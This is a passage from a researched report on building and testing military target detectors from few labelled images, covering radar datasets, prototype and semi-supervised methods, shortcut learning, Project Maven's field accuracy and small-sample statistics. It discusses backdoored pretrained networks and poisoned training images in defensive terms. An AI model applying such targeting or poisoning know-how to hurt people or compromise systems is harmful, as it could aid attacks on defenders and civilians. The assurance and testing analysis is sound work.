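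Li and colleagues excluded the test images from their pretraining collection, but it still held thousands of other MSTAR images. Their 93.4% with one label per class therefore measures performance on vehicle types the network had already seen, unlabelled, in pretraining. An agency looking for a rare launcher has few pictures of it, labelled or unlabelled. Inkawhich's rise from 22.1% to 51.7% suggests how much unlabelled pictures can contribute, and the agency should probably expect a result nearer the lower figure.

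The origin of a pretrained network matters too. Both Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and Wu and colleagues work at a radar institute in Nanjing. A Western agency could repeat their methods on its own images with little risk. If it used their trained networks, it would have to consider whether somebody had trained them to miss a vehicle with a particular marking. A test on ten ordinary launcher images would not reveal that. Web images carry a milder version of the same risk, because an opponent can post pictures online and a person checking one image a second would need 54 years to look through 1.7 billion.

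### Prototype classification

Once a network produces useful embeddings, the simplest way to use a handful of labelled examples is to average the embeddings in each class. Snell and colleagues published this method in 2017 as prototypical networks. Each average is called a prototype, and the method assigns a new image to the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's embedding.

prototype of class k = sum of the embeddings of class k's labelled images ÷ number of those images

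The squared distances from the new image to the prototypes also give a score for each class:

score for class k = exp(−d_k) ÷ sum of exp(−d_j) over all classes j

Here d_k is the squared distance from the new image's embedding to the prototype of class k. The scores add up to 1.

Suppose the agency wants to tell launchers apart from crane trucks and has three images of each. To keep the arithmetic short, let each embedding have only two numbers.

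| | Launcher | Crane truck |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | (8, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Image 2 | (7, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Image 3 | (9, 3) | (4, 3) |
| **Prototype** | **(8, 4)** | **(3, 4)** |

A new image has the embedding (6, 4). Its squared distance is 2² = 4 from the launcher prototype and 3² = 9 from the crane truck prototype, so the method labels the image "launcher". The score for that label is e⁻⁴ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁹) = 0.993.

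If the second launcher image had instead shown the missile raised, with the embedding (13, 5), the launcher prototype would have been (10, 4) and its squared distance from the new image would have been 16. The launcher score would have fallen to 0.001, and the method would have classified the same new image as "crane truck". In both cases, the method gives its chosen class a score close to 1.

Prototypes from 24 images would move less, but the results of any method that learns from a few examples depend to some extent on which examples it gets. A single score reflects only one draw of training images. Developers can see how much the draw matters by training repeatedly on different subsets, say 12 of the 24 launcher images each time, and reporting the range of results as well as the average. The range probably understates the real variation, because every subset comes from the same 24 images,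 which may show only a few launchers.

The embeddings come from training on other classes. In the original method, the developer trains the network on thousands of small practice problems, each with a few classes and a few labelled images per class, until the nearest prototype is usually the right one. This requires a large labelled dataset of similar objects. If that dataset contains no crane trucks, the network may never have been trained to distinguish between long vehicles with something on their backs, and it could give launchers and crane trucks nearly the same embeddings. Testers therefore need to know which lookalikes the practice problems included.

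The method also assigns every image to one of the classes it was given. An image chip of empty ground is assigned to the class with the nearest prototype, unless the developers add a background class or reject images beyond a chosen distance from every prototype. Choosing that distance takes labelled examples too.

### Learning from unlabelled images

Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled examples to label the rest of the data automatically. *Reducing the Cost of Training Security Classifier* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) describes two common versions. In one of these, self-training, the developer trains a model on the labelled examples and runs it on the unlabelled ones. The developer then adds the model's most confident answers, called pseudo-labels, to the training set as if they were labels, and trains again.

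Label propagation links each example to similar ones and passes labels along the links. Every unlabelled example repeatedly takes the weighted average of its neighbours' labels:

new label of example i = sum of (similarity of i and j × label of j) ÷ sum of the similarities

If a chip has a similarity of 3 to a known launcher (label 1) and 1 to a chip of empty ground (label 0), its new label is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The known labels stay fixed, and the process repeats until the other labels stop changing.

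Shu and colleagues tuned this approach on Twitter spam, malicious web links and network attacks. With a tenth of the labels, they did about as well as with all of them, and sometimes better. Both versions rely on similar examples having the same label. That fails for a good dummy launcher, whose embedding lies close to those of real launchers.

Self-training has a worse problem when the target is rare. In a million chips with five launchers, the detector described earlier flags four launchers and about 2,000 other chips. Self-training on these detections would add four correct launcher labels and about 2,000 wrong ones to the agency's original 24, so most of the launcher labels used to train the next model would be wrong. Even if a stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, self-training would still add about 20 wrong labels and at most five correct ones.

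Shu and colleagues warn that mistakes in self-training can reinforce themselves. The model's confidence can't be used to detect this, because it rises as the model trains on its own answers, or pseudo-labels. An analyst has to check a random sample of the pseudo-labels in each round and track whether the share of wrong ones is growing. The test set should contain only labels made by people, because otherwise the model is partly being marked against its own answers.

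### Letting the model choose what to label

In active learning, the developer trains a model on the existing labels, and a selection rule then picks the unlabelled chips that seem most useful for the analyst to label. The developer retrains the model with the new labels, and the cycle repeats. One common rule picks the chips with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Another trains several models and picks the chips on which they disagree most. When targets are very rare, it can make sense to label the highest-scoring chips, since few others contain a target.

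A detector can greatly reduce the cost of finding a launcher, which is nearly $28,000 when an analyst reads chips at random. The detector flags 2,004 chips, four of which show launchers, so the analyst reads about 500 chips per launcher. At the same five seconds a chip and $100 an hour, that takes 42 minutes and costs about $70. Real candidates take longer to judge than empty ground, but even at a minute a chip, finding a launcher would cost far less than $28,000.

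When active learning gives an analyst a list of images ranked by the model's score, the analyst finds launchers that resemble those the model already detects. A netted launcher that scores 0.05 never reaches the top of the list, so the training set can grow without gaining any netted launchers. Dstl also cautioned in 2020 that, for deep networks or complex data, active learning needed careful tuning to beat labelling in arbitrary order.

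The main difficulty for assurance is that the chosen labels are a poor sample for measuring performance. Suppose the agency tests its detector on the 2,004 chips that the analyst has just checked. Every launcher among them scored above the 0.9 threshold, because that is how they got into the sample, so measured recall is 100%. True recall is 80%, because the detector missed the fifth launcher, which isn't in the sample. Picking chips with scores near 0.5 makes performance look worse than it is, because it fills the sample with hard cases.

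The safest course is to set aside a test set before active learning starts and never apply the selection rule to it. Testers can sometimes correct for a selection rule they control, but only if every chip had a known, nonzero chance of being picked. A developer who hands over labelled images should therefore say how each one was chosen.

### Recognition from a text description

A detector can also start with no labelled images of its target. In the older method, which Dstl described in 2020, experts list the target's visible attributes, such as tracks, a turret and a long gun for a tank. A network trained to recognise those attributes on other objects can then find the combination. The best systems of the time scored over 80% on a standard set of animal pictures and over 60% on everyday scenes.

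Newer models learn from images with captions. One network turns an image into an embedding, another turns a caption into one, and training brings the embeddings of each image and its caption close together. To classify a satellite image, the developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "a satellite photo of a harbour" or "a satellite photo of a forest", uses the sentences' embeddings as prototypes, and picks the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's embedding.

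El Khoury, Zanella and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adaptation Benchmark for Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models*, tested vision-language models on ten public datasets of overhead scenes, none of them used in pretraining. With text alone, the best model averaged 64.1%, ranging from 28.8% on one dataset to 87.0% on another. One labelled image per class raised the average to 79.7%, and 16 raised it to 94.0%. Of five adaptation methods, the one that did worst with one label per class did best with 16, so an agency choosing a method from a published comparison should look for a comparison that used about as many labels as it has.

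Many captions mention ordinary scenes like these. Few captions name a rare launcher correctly, and none names a secret one, so the agency would have to describe how the launcher looks from above. A description such as "a long eight-wheeled truck carrying a tube" would also fit many civilian vehicles.

Recognising vehicles in radar images is harder still. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports early tests in which embeddings from caption-trained models, including one built for radar, did much worse on MSTAR than networks trained on the task. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a model that answers written questions about radar images, but its training still used 233 to 299 labelled examples of each vehicle type.

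Working from text helps assurance by leaving all 40 launcher images available for testing. The agency loses this advantage as soon as somebody tries ten wordings on those images and keeps the best, because the images have then served as a validation set. Since the model's information about the target's appearance comes entirely from the pretraining captions, testers also have to ask whether the words mean the same in those captions as they do to the analysts. On the web, "launcher" could mean a rocket on a pad, a grenade launcher or a piece of software.

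### DARPA's targets and recent scores

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to advance all of these methods through its Learning with Less Labels programme. It wanted to cut the data needed to build a model from scratch by a factor of a million, and to let developers adapt an existing model to new conditions with hundreds of labels (DARPA, 2018). It set the second target because a new sensor or viewpoint can degrade a model so badly that retraining it takes nearly as many labels as starting again (DARPA, *Learning with Less Labeling*). The programme also aimed to prove mathematically how little data learning requires, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Efficient artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning models are focus of DARPA* (2018).

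Burghouts, a participant, writes in *darpa lwll* (2021) that the teams worked on image classification, object detection and video classification, and calls detecting an object from a single label the key question. DARPA also sponsored *TAGLETS* (2021), a system that trains several models in different ways on labelled images, unlabelled images and images borrowed from other datasets, then trains a final model to reproduce their combined predictions. It outperformed the best transfer-learning and semi-supervised methods of the time.

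The scores below come from work published in 2025 and 2026, outside the programme.

| Task | Source | Labels per class | Score | Spread reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten military vehicles, radar (MSTAR) | Li and colleagues | 5 | 98.7% | None |
| Ten military vehicles, radar (MSTAR) | Wang and colleagues | 1 / 5 | 89.6% / 95.0% | None |
| Five aircraft types, radar | Wang and colleagues | 1 / 2 | 55.9% / 65.7% | None |
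| 40 civilian vehicles, radar | Inkawhich | 10 / 100 | 51.7% / 82.7% | None; average of ten draws |
| Overhead scenes, ten datasets | El Khoury and colleagues | 1 / 16 | 79.7% / 94.0% | None; average of three runs |
| Mine-like objects, other objects and seabed, sonar | Kwon and colleagues | About 300 | 0.820 (F1) | ±0.018 over ten runs |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best possible.

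Progress on MSTAR has been fast, but it is now an easy test. The 2021 method in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored 72.3% with five labels per class. In 2020, Dstl put the best result for distinguishing just five classes of everyday object, also with five labels per class, at about 80%. MSTAR's usual training and test images differ by only two degrees in viewing angle, and networks with full training sets have scored near 99% for years, partly by using the background behind the vehicles.

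DARPA's adaptation target looks realistic for some tasks. On the overhead scenes, 16 labels per class, or 160 to 736 per dataset, gave 94.0% accuracy. On the 40 types of civilian vehicle, ten labels per type, or 400 in total, gave 51.7%. The target of a millionfold reduction in labels is far away. On the same vehicles, a full training set of about 1,700 labels per type gave 99.4% accuracy, but a reduction of only 17-fold, to 100 per type, lowered it to 82.7%.

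The last column is the weakest part of this evidence. Inkawhich trained on ten different random draws of labelled images but published only the averages, so a developer with a single draw cannot tell how far from 51.7% its own model might score. Kwon and colleagues report a spread, but across repeated training runs, which may not have used different examples. Their model's F1 of 0.820 exceeds DINOv3's 0.810 by less than DINOv3's spread of ±0.025. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.4 percentage points, equivalent to less than half an image in a test set of 110. Scores copied from one paper to another also need checking. Wang and colleagues report 90.3% on MSTAR with five labels per class for a 2024 method called PD, while Li and colleagues report 70.2%.

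All six rows of the table concern classification, in which somebody has already cut out the piece of image to be judged. Finding the object in a large scene is harder, and the only few-label detectors Dstl knew of in 2020 worked on simple research datasets. Researchers now hold competitions in few-label detection, including *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (2026), where detectors have to cope with unfamiliar kinds of image. The launcher search is a detection problem with about 200,000 empty chips for every target. Only the sonar test in the table includes any background, and its 110 patches in total are too few to measure a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. Even that rate would give the analyst about 200 false alarms for every launcher in the search area.

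## Wrong cues and unstable models from small training sets

Li and colleagues' score of 98.7% on MSTAR would be weak evidence that their network recognises vehicles if each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of ground in both the training and the test images. A network could then score almost as well by recognising the ground alone.

### How a network picks up the wrong cue

Training favours any feature that separates the labelled classes. If all 24 of the agency's training launchers stand on gravel pads, and few of the empty chips contain gravel, the network can reduce its training error by detecting gravel. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The ten test launchers come from the same archive and probably stand on gravel too, so the test would not reveal the problem. A detector that relies on gravel will miss launchers parked in woods and raise false alarms in regions full of quarries.

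Small collections make shortcuts likely because a few sites will share many features by chance. Suppose the agency has pictures of launchers at three sites and of crane trucks at another three, and half of all sites have a fence, regardless of vehicle. The chance that all three launcher sites have a fence and none of the crane truck sites does is (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. Images contain many such features, and if 1,000 of them varied independently, about 16 would appear by chance at every launcher site and no crane truck site. With 20 sites for each vehicle, the chance of even one of the 1,000 doing so drops to about one in a billion.

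These numbers are only illustrative, because real features don't vary independently, but they show why the number of sites can matter more than the number of images. Photographing the same six sites 100 times each would expose misleading cues that change from day to day, such as shadows, but not fixed ones, such as the fences. Likewise, if every picture shows the same launcher, its paint scheme is as good a cue as its shape.

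In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) found spurious correlations in a fifth of the 30 leading security papers they reviewed. They note that a correlation that misleads in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and advise developers to define the objective first and then check what the model has learned against it. Cannaday and colleagues' detector could properly use the layout of roads and pads, because its target was the whole missile site. An agency looking for launchers that have left their bases can't rely on that layout.

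### The network that learned the weather

The best-known example of a shortcut is a story about tanks. In a common version, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than guessing. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test set in this version had the same flaw as the training set, so it did not reveal the problem.

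The story of a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned an irrelevant cue in the photographs is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions told since the early 1990s, finds that they disagree about the decade, the country, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or the developing of the film. None of them leads back to an original report. When Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published the story in 1992, they called it a legend.

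Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, and the Army agency funding it thought well enough of the results to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later recalled hearing a talk at about that time on a network that detected tanks. He recalled telling the speaker that the picture with tanks looked sunny and the one without looked cloudy, so the network might only be measuring brightness. The essay suggests that later retellings presented his guess as a finding. If the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system, the guess was probably wrong, because their method reduced the photographs to outlines, which removes most differences in overall brightness.

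### What MSTAR's background gives away

MSTAR is a better example because its images are public and anybody can repeat the experiments. The public release shows ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer, from all sides at a resolution of one foot (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023, *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*). The standard test uses the same individual vehicles as the training set.

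Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, trace the weakness to how the images were collected. The collectors often recorded all the images of one vehicle type against the same background, so each type comes with its own clutter, the radar reflections from the ground around the vehicle. Researchers have warned about this since 2004.

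One way to test for the problem is to train a network on whole images, then blank out part of each test image. In an experiment that Peng and colleagues cite, accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the background and to 27% without the vehicle. The drop to 33% shows that the network used the background, but it may overstate how much, because the network had not been trained on blanked images.

Another way to check for background cues is to train a new network on the background alone. An early attempt reached just over 40% accuracy. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, by Mousa Shaya, repeated the test in 2026 with ConvNeXt, a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel-wide image in both training and testing, leaving a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly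 73.3% of the time.

Shaya ran similar tests on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types, recorded in five scenes to avoid MSTAR's problem. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| What the network was shown | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
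| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The first two columns show that either the background or the square around the vehicle is enough for a fairly high score, but not which of the two a network uses when it has both. In the last column, the network was trained on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on factories, streets and woodland. Hiding most of the background raised its accuracy by eight points, so the network had been using the background and was misled by it.

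The vehicle itself may not account for all of the 30.8%. The square was 80 pixels wide, and a typical vehicle's box was only 45, so about two-thirds of what remained was still ground or shadow.

Networks can keep relying on background clutter after one cause of that reliance is removed. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) measured how much the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter each contributed to a network's answers on MSTAR. The clutter contributed partly because the contrast between vehicle and ground is similar in the training and test images. Varying that contrast at random reduced the clutter's share, but large networks still fitted the ground's texture.

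### When the viewing angle becomes a cue

An archive usually holds images of common vehicles from many angles and of a rare one from very few. Shaya simulated this by varying the depression angle, or how steeply the radar points down. A network trained on all 40 vehicle types at 15° was right 22.4% of the time at 60°. Shaya then gave it training images at 60° for 30 of the types, keeping the number of images per type the same. Its accuracy on the other ten types fell to 9.0%, and it assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle.

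This is probably because the network learned to associate steep views with those 30 types. Adding many new pictures of common trucks could therefore make the agency's detector worse at recognising the launcher. The effect was small when the gap was only 15° (a fall from 71.0% to 68.6%), so the agency should compare the angle of each new image with the angles in its existing pictures of the launcher.

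### Same examples, different models

Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of new layers and the order of the training images. A number called the seed fixes these choices. When the training images contain two cues that work equally well, the seed can determine which one the network uses.

Suppose one seed gives the agency a detector that relies mostly on the launcher's outline, while another gives one that relies mostly on gravel. Both find eight of the ten test launchers, but in woodland the first might find seven in ten and the second only one. The agency cannot use the test to choose between them, a problem researchers call underspecification.

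There is little public evidence on how large these differences get. In Shaya's experiments, the standard deviation across three seeds was only 0.1 percentage points on held-out images from the training scenes and 0.8 on new scenes. But those networks had about 20,000 training images, so an agency with 24 has to measure the spread for itself. Even when an average stays the same, the answers on individual images can change.

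**Retraining over many seeds.** Developers keep the 24 images fixed, train perhaps 20 detectors with different seeds and compare their detections image by image. Two detectors that each find eight of ten launchers might miss the same two, or miss four different ones between them. Running all 20 on unlabelled images from places and seasons missing from the training set is also useful, because measuring disagreement takes no labels. If the detectors disagree about a snowy region, some of them must be wrong there, regardless of their test scores. If they agree, the result doesn't depend on the seed, but they may all be relying on the same wrong cue, such as gravel.

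Developers shouldn't keep whichever seed does best on the test set. A detector with a true recall of 80% has an 11% chance of finding all ten test launchers. If the 20 detectors made their mistakes independently, there would be a 90% chance that at least one got a perfect score by luck.

In leave-one-out retraining, developers train 24 detectors, each without one of the launcher images, and look at how the scores change. They should repeat each run with the same few random seeds, because otherwise they can't separate the effect of the missing image from that of the seed. Five seeds make 120 runs, which are quick if most of the network stays frozen.

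| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The omitted image's own score drops sharply, say from 0.97 to 0.30 | Nothing else in the set resembles it. It may show an unusual view, such as the only netted launcher, or have the wrong label |
| Scores on many other images change | The detector depends heavily on this image, so its label and origin need checking |
| Little changes | No single image decides the outcome, but the detector may still use a cue that all 24 share |

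Leaving one image out of training reveals little if two others show the same launcher on the same day, so developers should also leave out whole sites and whole vehicles. If recall falls on the omitted site, the detector was probably using local cues. This test can't detect reliance on a feature that every site shares, such as a gravel pad. Developers then have to alter the images, for example by covering each launcher with a patch of nearby ground. If the detector still gives the altered image a score of 0.95, it is responding to the surroundings. Arp and colleagues also recommend explanation techniques, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the answer, but note that these have limitations.

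### Why one bad example matters more

The prototype method described earlier, which averages the embeddings of each class, shows how the influence of one bad example depends on the size of the set. If one of n images is wrong, the prototype becomes

prototype = m + (x − m) ÷ n

where m is the average embedding of the correct images and x is the embedding of the wrong one. In the earlier example the launcher prototype was (8, 4) and the crane truck prototype was (3, 4). Suppose somebody labels a crane truck with the embedding (3, 4) as a launcher. In a set of three, the launcher prototype moves to (6.33, 4), and the method starts to classify a crane truck at (5, 4) as a launcher. In a set of 24, the prototype moves only to (7.79, 4), and that truck keeps its correct label.

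Full network training has no formula this simple, but each example's influence still shrinks as the number of examples grows. Developers often worsen the problem by giving rare classes extra weight so that the empty chips don't dominate training. If 24 launcher images and 24,000 empty chips get equal total weight, each launcher image counts as much as 1,000 empty chips.

Data poisoning is the deliberate version of this problem, in which someone plants or alters training examples to change how the model behaves. An opponent who can choose x does more damage than an honest mistake would. If the opponent also knows that the agency is short of launcher pictures, supplying poisoned ones is an obvious way to attack.

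Having only 40 images helps the defender, who can check them one by one. Besides the independent second reading described earlier, the agency can record which sensor took each image, when, and who has handled it since, and store a digital fingerprint that will reveal any later change to the file. Leave-one-out retraining helps to find a single odd image, but if several images were planted, the rest can preserve their effect on the model when one is removed. The agency should therefore also retrain without each supplier's images in turn. The test images should come from a different supplier where possible, since somebody who controls both sets can make a poisoned model pass the test.

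Arp and colleagues support cleaning doubtful labels out of training data but warn against removing doubtful examples from the test data, because that would make the test easier than real use. These checks have the same weakness as tests of a borrowed network. If an altered image affects only how the model classifies vehicles with a certain marking, retraining without that image won't change the test results unless the test set includes vehicles with that marking. Controlling where images come from therefore protects better than any test of the finished model.

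### Do large pretrained models solve this?

One reply is that all this belongs to an era of small networks. A model pretrained on millions of varied pictures already represents shapes well, so it should have less need of gravel. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues along these lines, adding that developers now even out brightness and train on shifted and flipped copies of each image. It cites a comparison in which an older kind of classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs, while a neural network used the horse. (The same network may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky.)

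Shaya's ConvNeXt had all of these safeguards. It was pretrained, its images had standardised contrast, and its training included flipped and shifted copies. It still reached 73.3% accuracy on MSTAR with no vehicle in view.

Pretraining on radar images did no better. SARATR-X, published in 2025, learned from about 180,000 radar images and scored about the same as ConvNeXt on whole images in the standard tests. With the vehicle removed, it scored higher than ConvNeXt, at 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes it reached only 16.8% on whole images, and hiding most of the background raised that to 26.1%. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a lot about the texture of the ground, but hasn't tested this. The comparison covers one radar model and one way of adapting it, and ATRNet-STAR's makers found SARATR-X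 slightly ahead of ConvNeXt in new scenes (19.5% against 16.5%). In both sets of tests, both models failed on most images from new scenes.

This also casts some doubt on Inkawhich's rise from 22.1% to 51.7%, which came from unlabelled images in the vehicle dataset's own training set. That dataset has the same numbers of vehicle types and training images as ATRNet-STAR, whose standard test splits the images at random, so the training and test images show the same vehicles in the same scenes. Part of the gain may have come from learning those scenes. The radar evidence so far does not justify skipping the background checks.

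### Maven's accuracy outside the desert

The best-known field accuracy figures for a military recogniser are for Project Maven. The Kyiv Independent reported in April 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60% and adds that the training data came mainly from deserts. Both took the numbers from Bloomberg, whose reporter Katrina Manson had written a magazine story about Maven.

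These figures describe models that the Pentagon has since retrained. The figures were also hard to interpret at the time, because the reports don't give the number of tanks in the test or the rate of false alarms.

Maven had trouble with unfamiliar surroundings from the start. In its first deployment, in 2017, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, then about 80% after a little over a week and six updates, according to a Defense One report that UAS Vision republished. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the area had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that were missing from some of the training videos. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the detections in the early work in Somalia were wrong. The two accounts may describe different places or measures.

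Most of what has become public since 2024 also comes from Manson. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, says that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In an interview with The Wire China, Manson said that scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%, and that the models couldn't recognise objects in snow or tell when a tank had lost its turret. The Americans collected new satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, contractors retrained the models on them, and the scores began to recover, though Manson didn't say how far. Images of a column on a road show many tanks but little variety of background, so retraining on them can introduce a new shortcut while removing an old one.

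These falls would be expected if the models had learned desert backgrounds, but the falls could have other causes. Snow hides parts of a tank as well as the ground around it, and a tank without a turret has a different shape. Separating these causes would take experiments like Shaya's on Maven's own images, and none has been published.

Later accounts give few figures for Maven's accuracy. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps rechecks the system against its analysts every 90 days, but AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports only that a general gave it a "C" in 2024. *Point, click, destroy* says that Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition on board certain autonomous drones had not been successful. CSIS's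 *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, but gives no detection accuracy.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. In one case, during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor says they were farm workers driving home, though the US military rejected his claim. A test of vehicle detection would have counted Maven's output that night as correct.

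## How many test examples a performance claim needs

The agency has to decide how many of its 40 launcher images to keep for testing. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of their data, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). For the agency, that is four to 12 images. If it keeps 12 and the detector finds every launcher, the agency still couldn't be very sure that the detector's recall is above 80%, because a detector that misses one launcher in five on average would get a perfect score on 12 images about 7% of the time.

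### From a score to a range

The usual model for such a test is the binomial distribution. It assumes that the test images are independent random draws from the launchers the detector will meet, and that the detector finds each one with the same probability r, its true recall. The chance of finding exactly k launchers out of n is then

P(k found) = C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. A detector with a true recall of 80% finds exactly eight of ten test launchers only 30% of the time. It finds six or fewer 12% of the time.

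Testers have the opposite problem, because they know the score and want the recall. Clopper and Pearson worked out an exact method in 1934. If a detector finds 18 of 20 launchers, it works like this:

1. Look for the lowest plausible recall. At a true recall of 68.3%, the chance of finding 18 or more is 2.5%, so anything lower would make the result a surprise.
2. Look for the highest plausible recall. At 98.8%, the chance of finding 18 or fewer is 2.5%.
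3. Report 90% recall with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%.

The 95% means that if testers repeated the test many times with fresh images, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true recall.

| Launchers found | Measured recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
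| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

These ranges cover only the luck of the draw. If all the test launchers stood on dry ground, the interval says nothing about snow.

Many published error bars come from a simpler formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ n), which relies on the bell curve. For 18 of 20 it gives 77% to 103%, and for 20 of 20 it gives a range of zero width, as if the detector could never miss. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tried several methods on 80,000 simulated tests of between three and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one to the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives ranges somewhat wider than necessary. For 18 of 20, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both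 run from about 70% to 97%.

Target recognition specialists have long known about this. Ross (2001), in *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics*, found that the true error rate of common interval methods could be off by as much as half, which he equated to needing 10 to 15% more samples. The choice of formula matters less than the number of images, because 20 launchers are too few to support a claim of 90% recall whichever formula is used. The more common failing is to give no interval at all. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that almost none of the tools for small AI evaluations quantify uncertainty, although proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST ask for confidence intervals.

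### The no-miss rule

Testers often want to know in advance how many images would support a given claim. The simplest plan is to require the detector to find every one. If its true recall were only r, it would pass with probability r^n. To claim a recall of at least r with 95% confidence, testers need that probability to be no more than 5%:

r^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(r)

For a recall of 90%, this is 2.996 ÷ 0.105 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29 images. The number rises with each miss that testers decide beforehand to allow.

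| Recall to claim | Images, no misses | Images, one miss allowed | Images, two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If the detector misses none of the test images, the agency can claim a recall of at least 47% with four images and 78% with 12. (These figures are slightly higher than the lower limits in the earlier table because a one-sided claim puts the whole 5% risk on one side.) Even if the agency used all 40 launcher images for testing and none for building the detector, it could claim only 93%.

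Testers must choose the number of images and the number of misses allowed before they start. Suppose they plan to use 29 images, see one miss, and then add 17 more so that they can use the one-miss column. A detector with a true recall of 90% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 4.7% to 7.2%.

Reversing the rule gives a shortcut for events that never happened in a test. If a detector missed nothing in n images, the highest plausible miss rate q satisfies (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30 images, it gives a maximum miss rate of 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. It is too rough for very small tests: for four images, it gives 75%, while the exact figure is 53%.

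The rule is more useful for false alarms, because empty chips are plentiful. If the detector had raised no false alarms on 10,000 empty chips, its false alarm rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would raise 300 false alarms per million chips in an archive with five launchers per million.

### How many misses to allow

A no-miss test is simple, but it fails many good detectors. One with a true recall of 95% has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 of 29 examples. The US military has argued about this problem in helmet testing. The National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) describes how the Army used to approve a helmet design if none of 20 shots, five at each of four helmets, went through. The Pentagon's test office replaced this with 240 shots at 48 helmets and allowed up to 17 penetrations. Representative Louise Slaughter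 objected in 2012 that the new plan posed an "unacceptably high risk" to soldiers, according to *A Review of Combat Helmet Acceptance Testing*.

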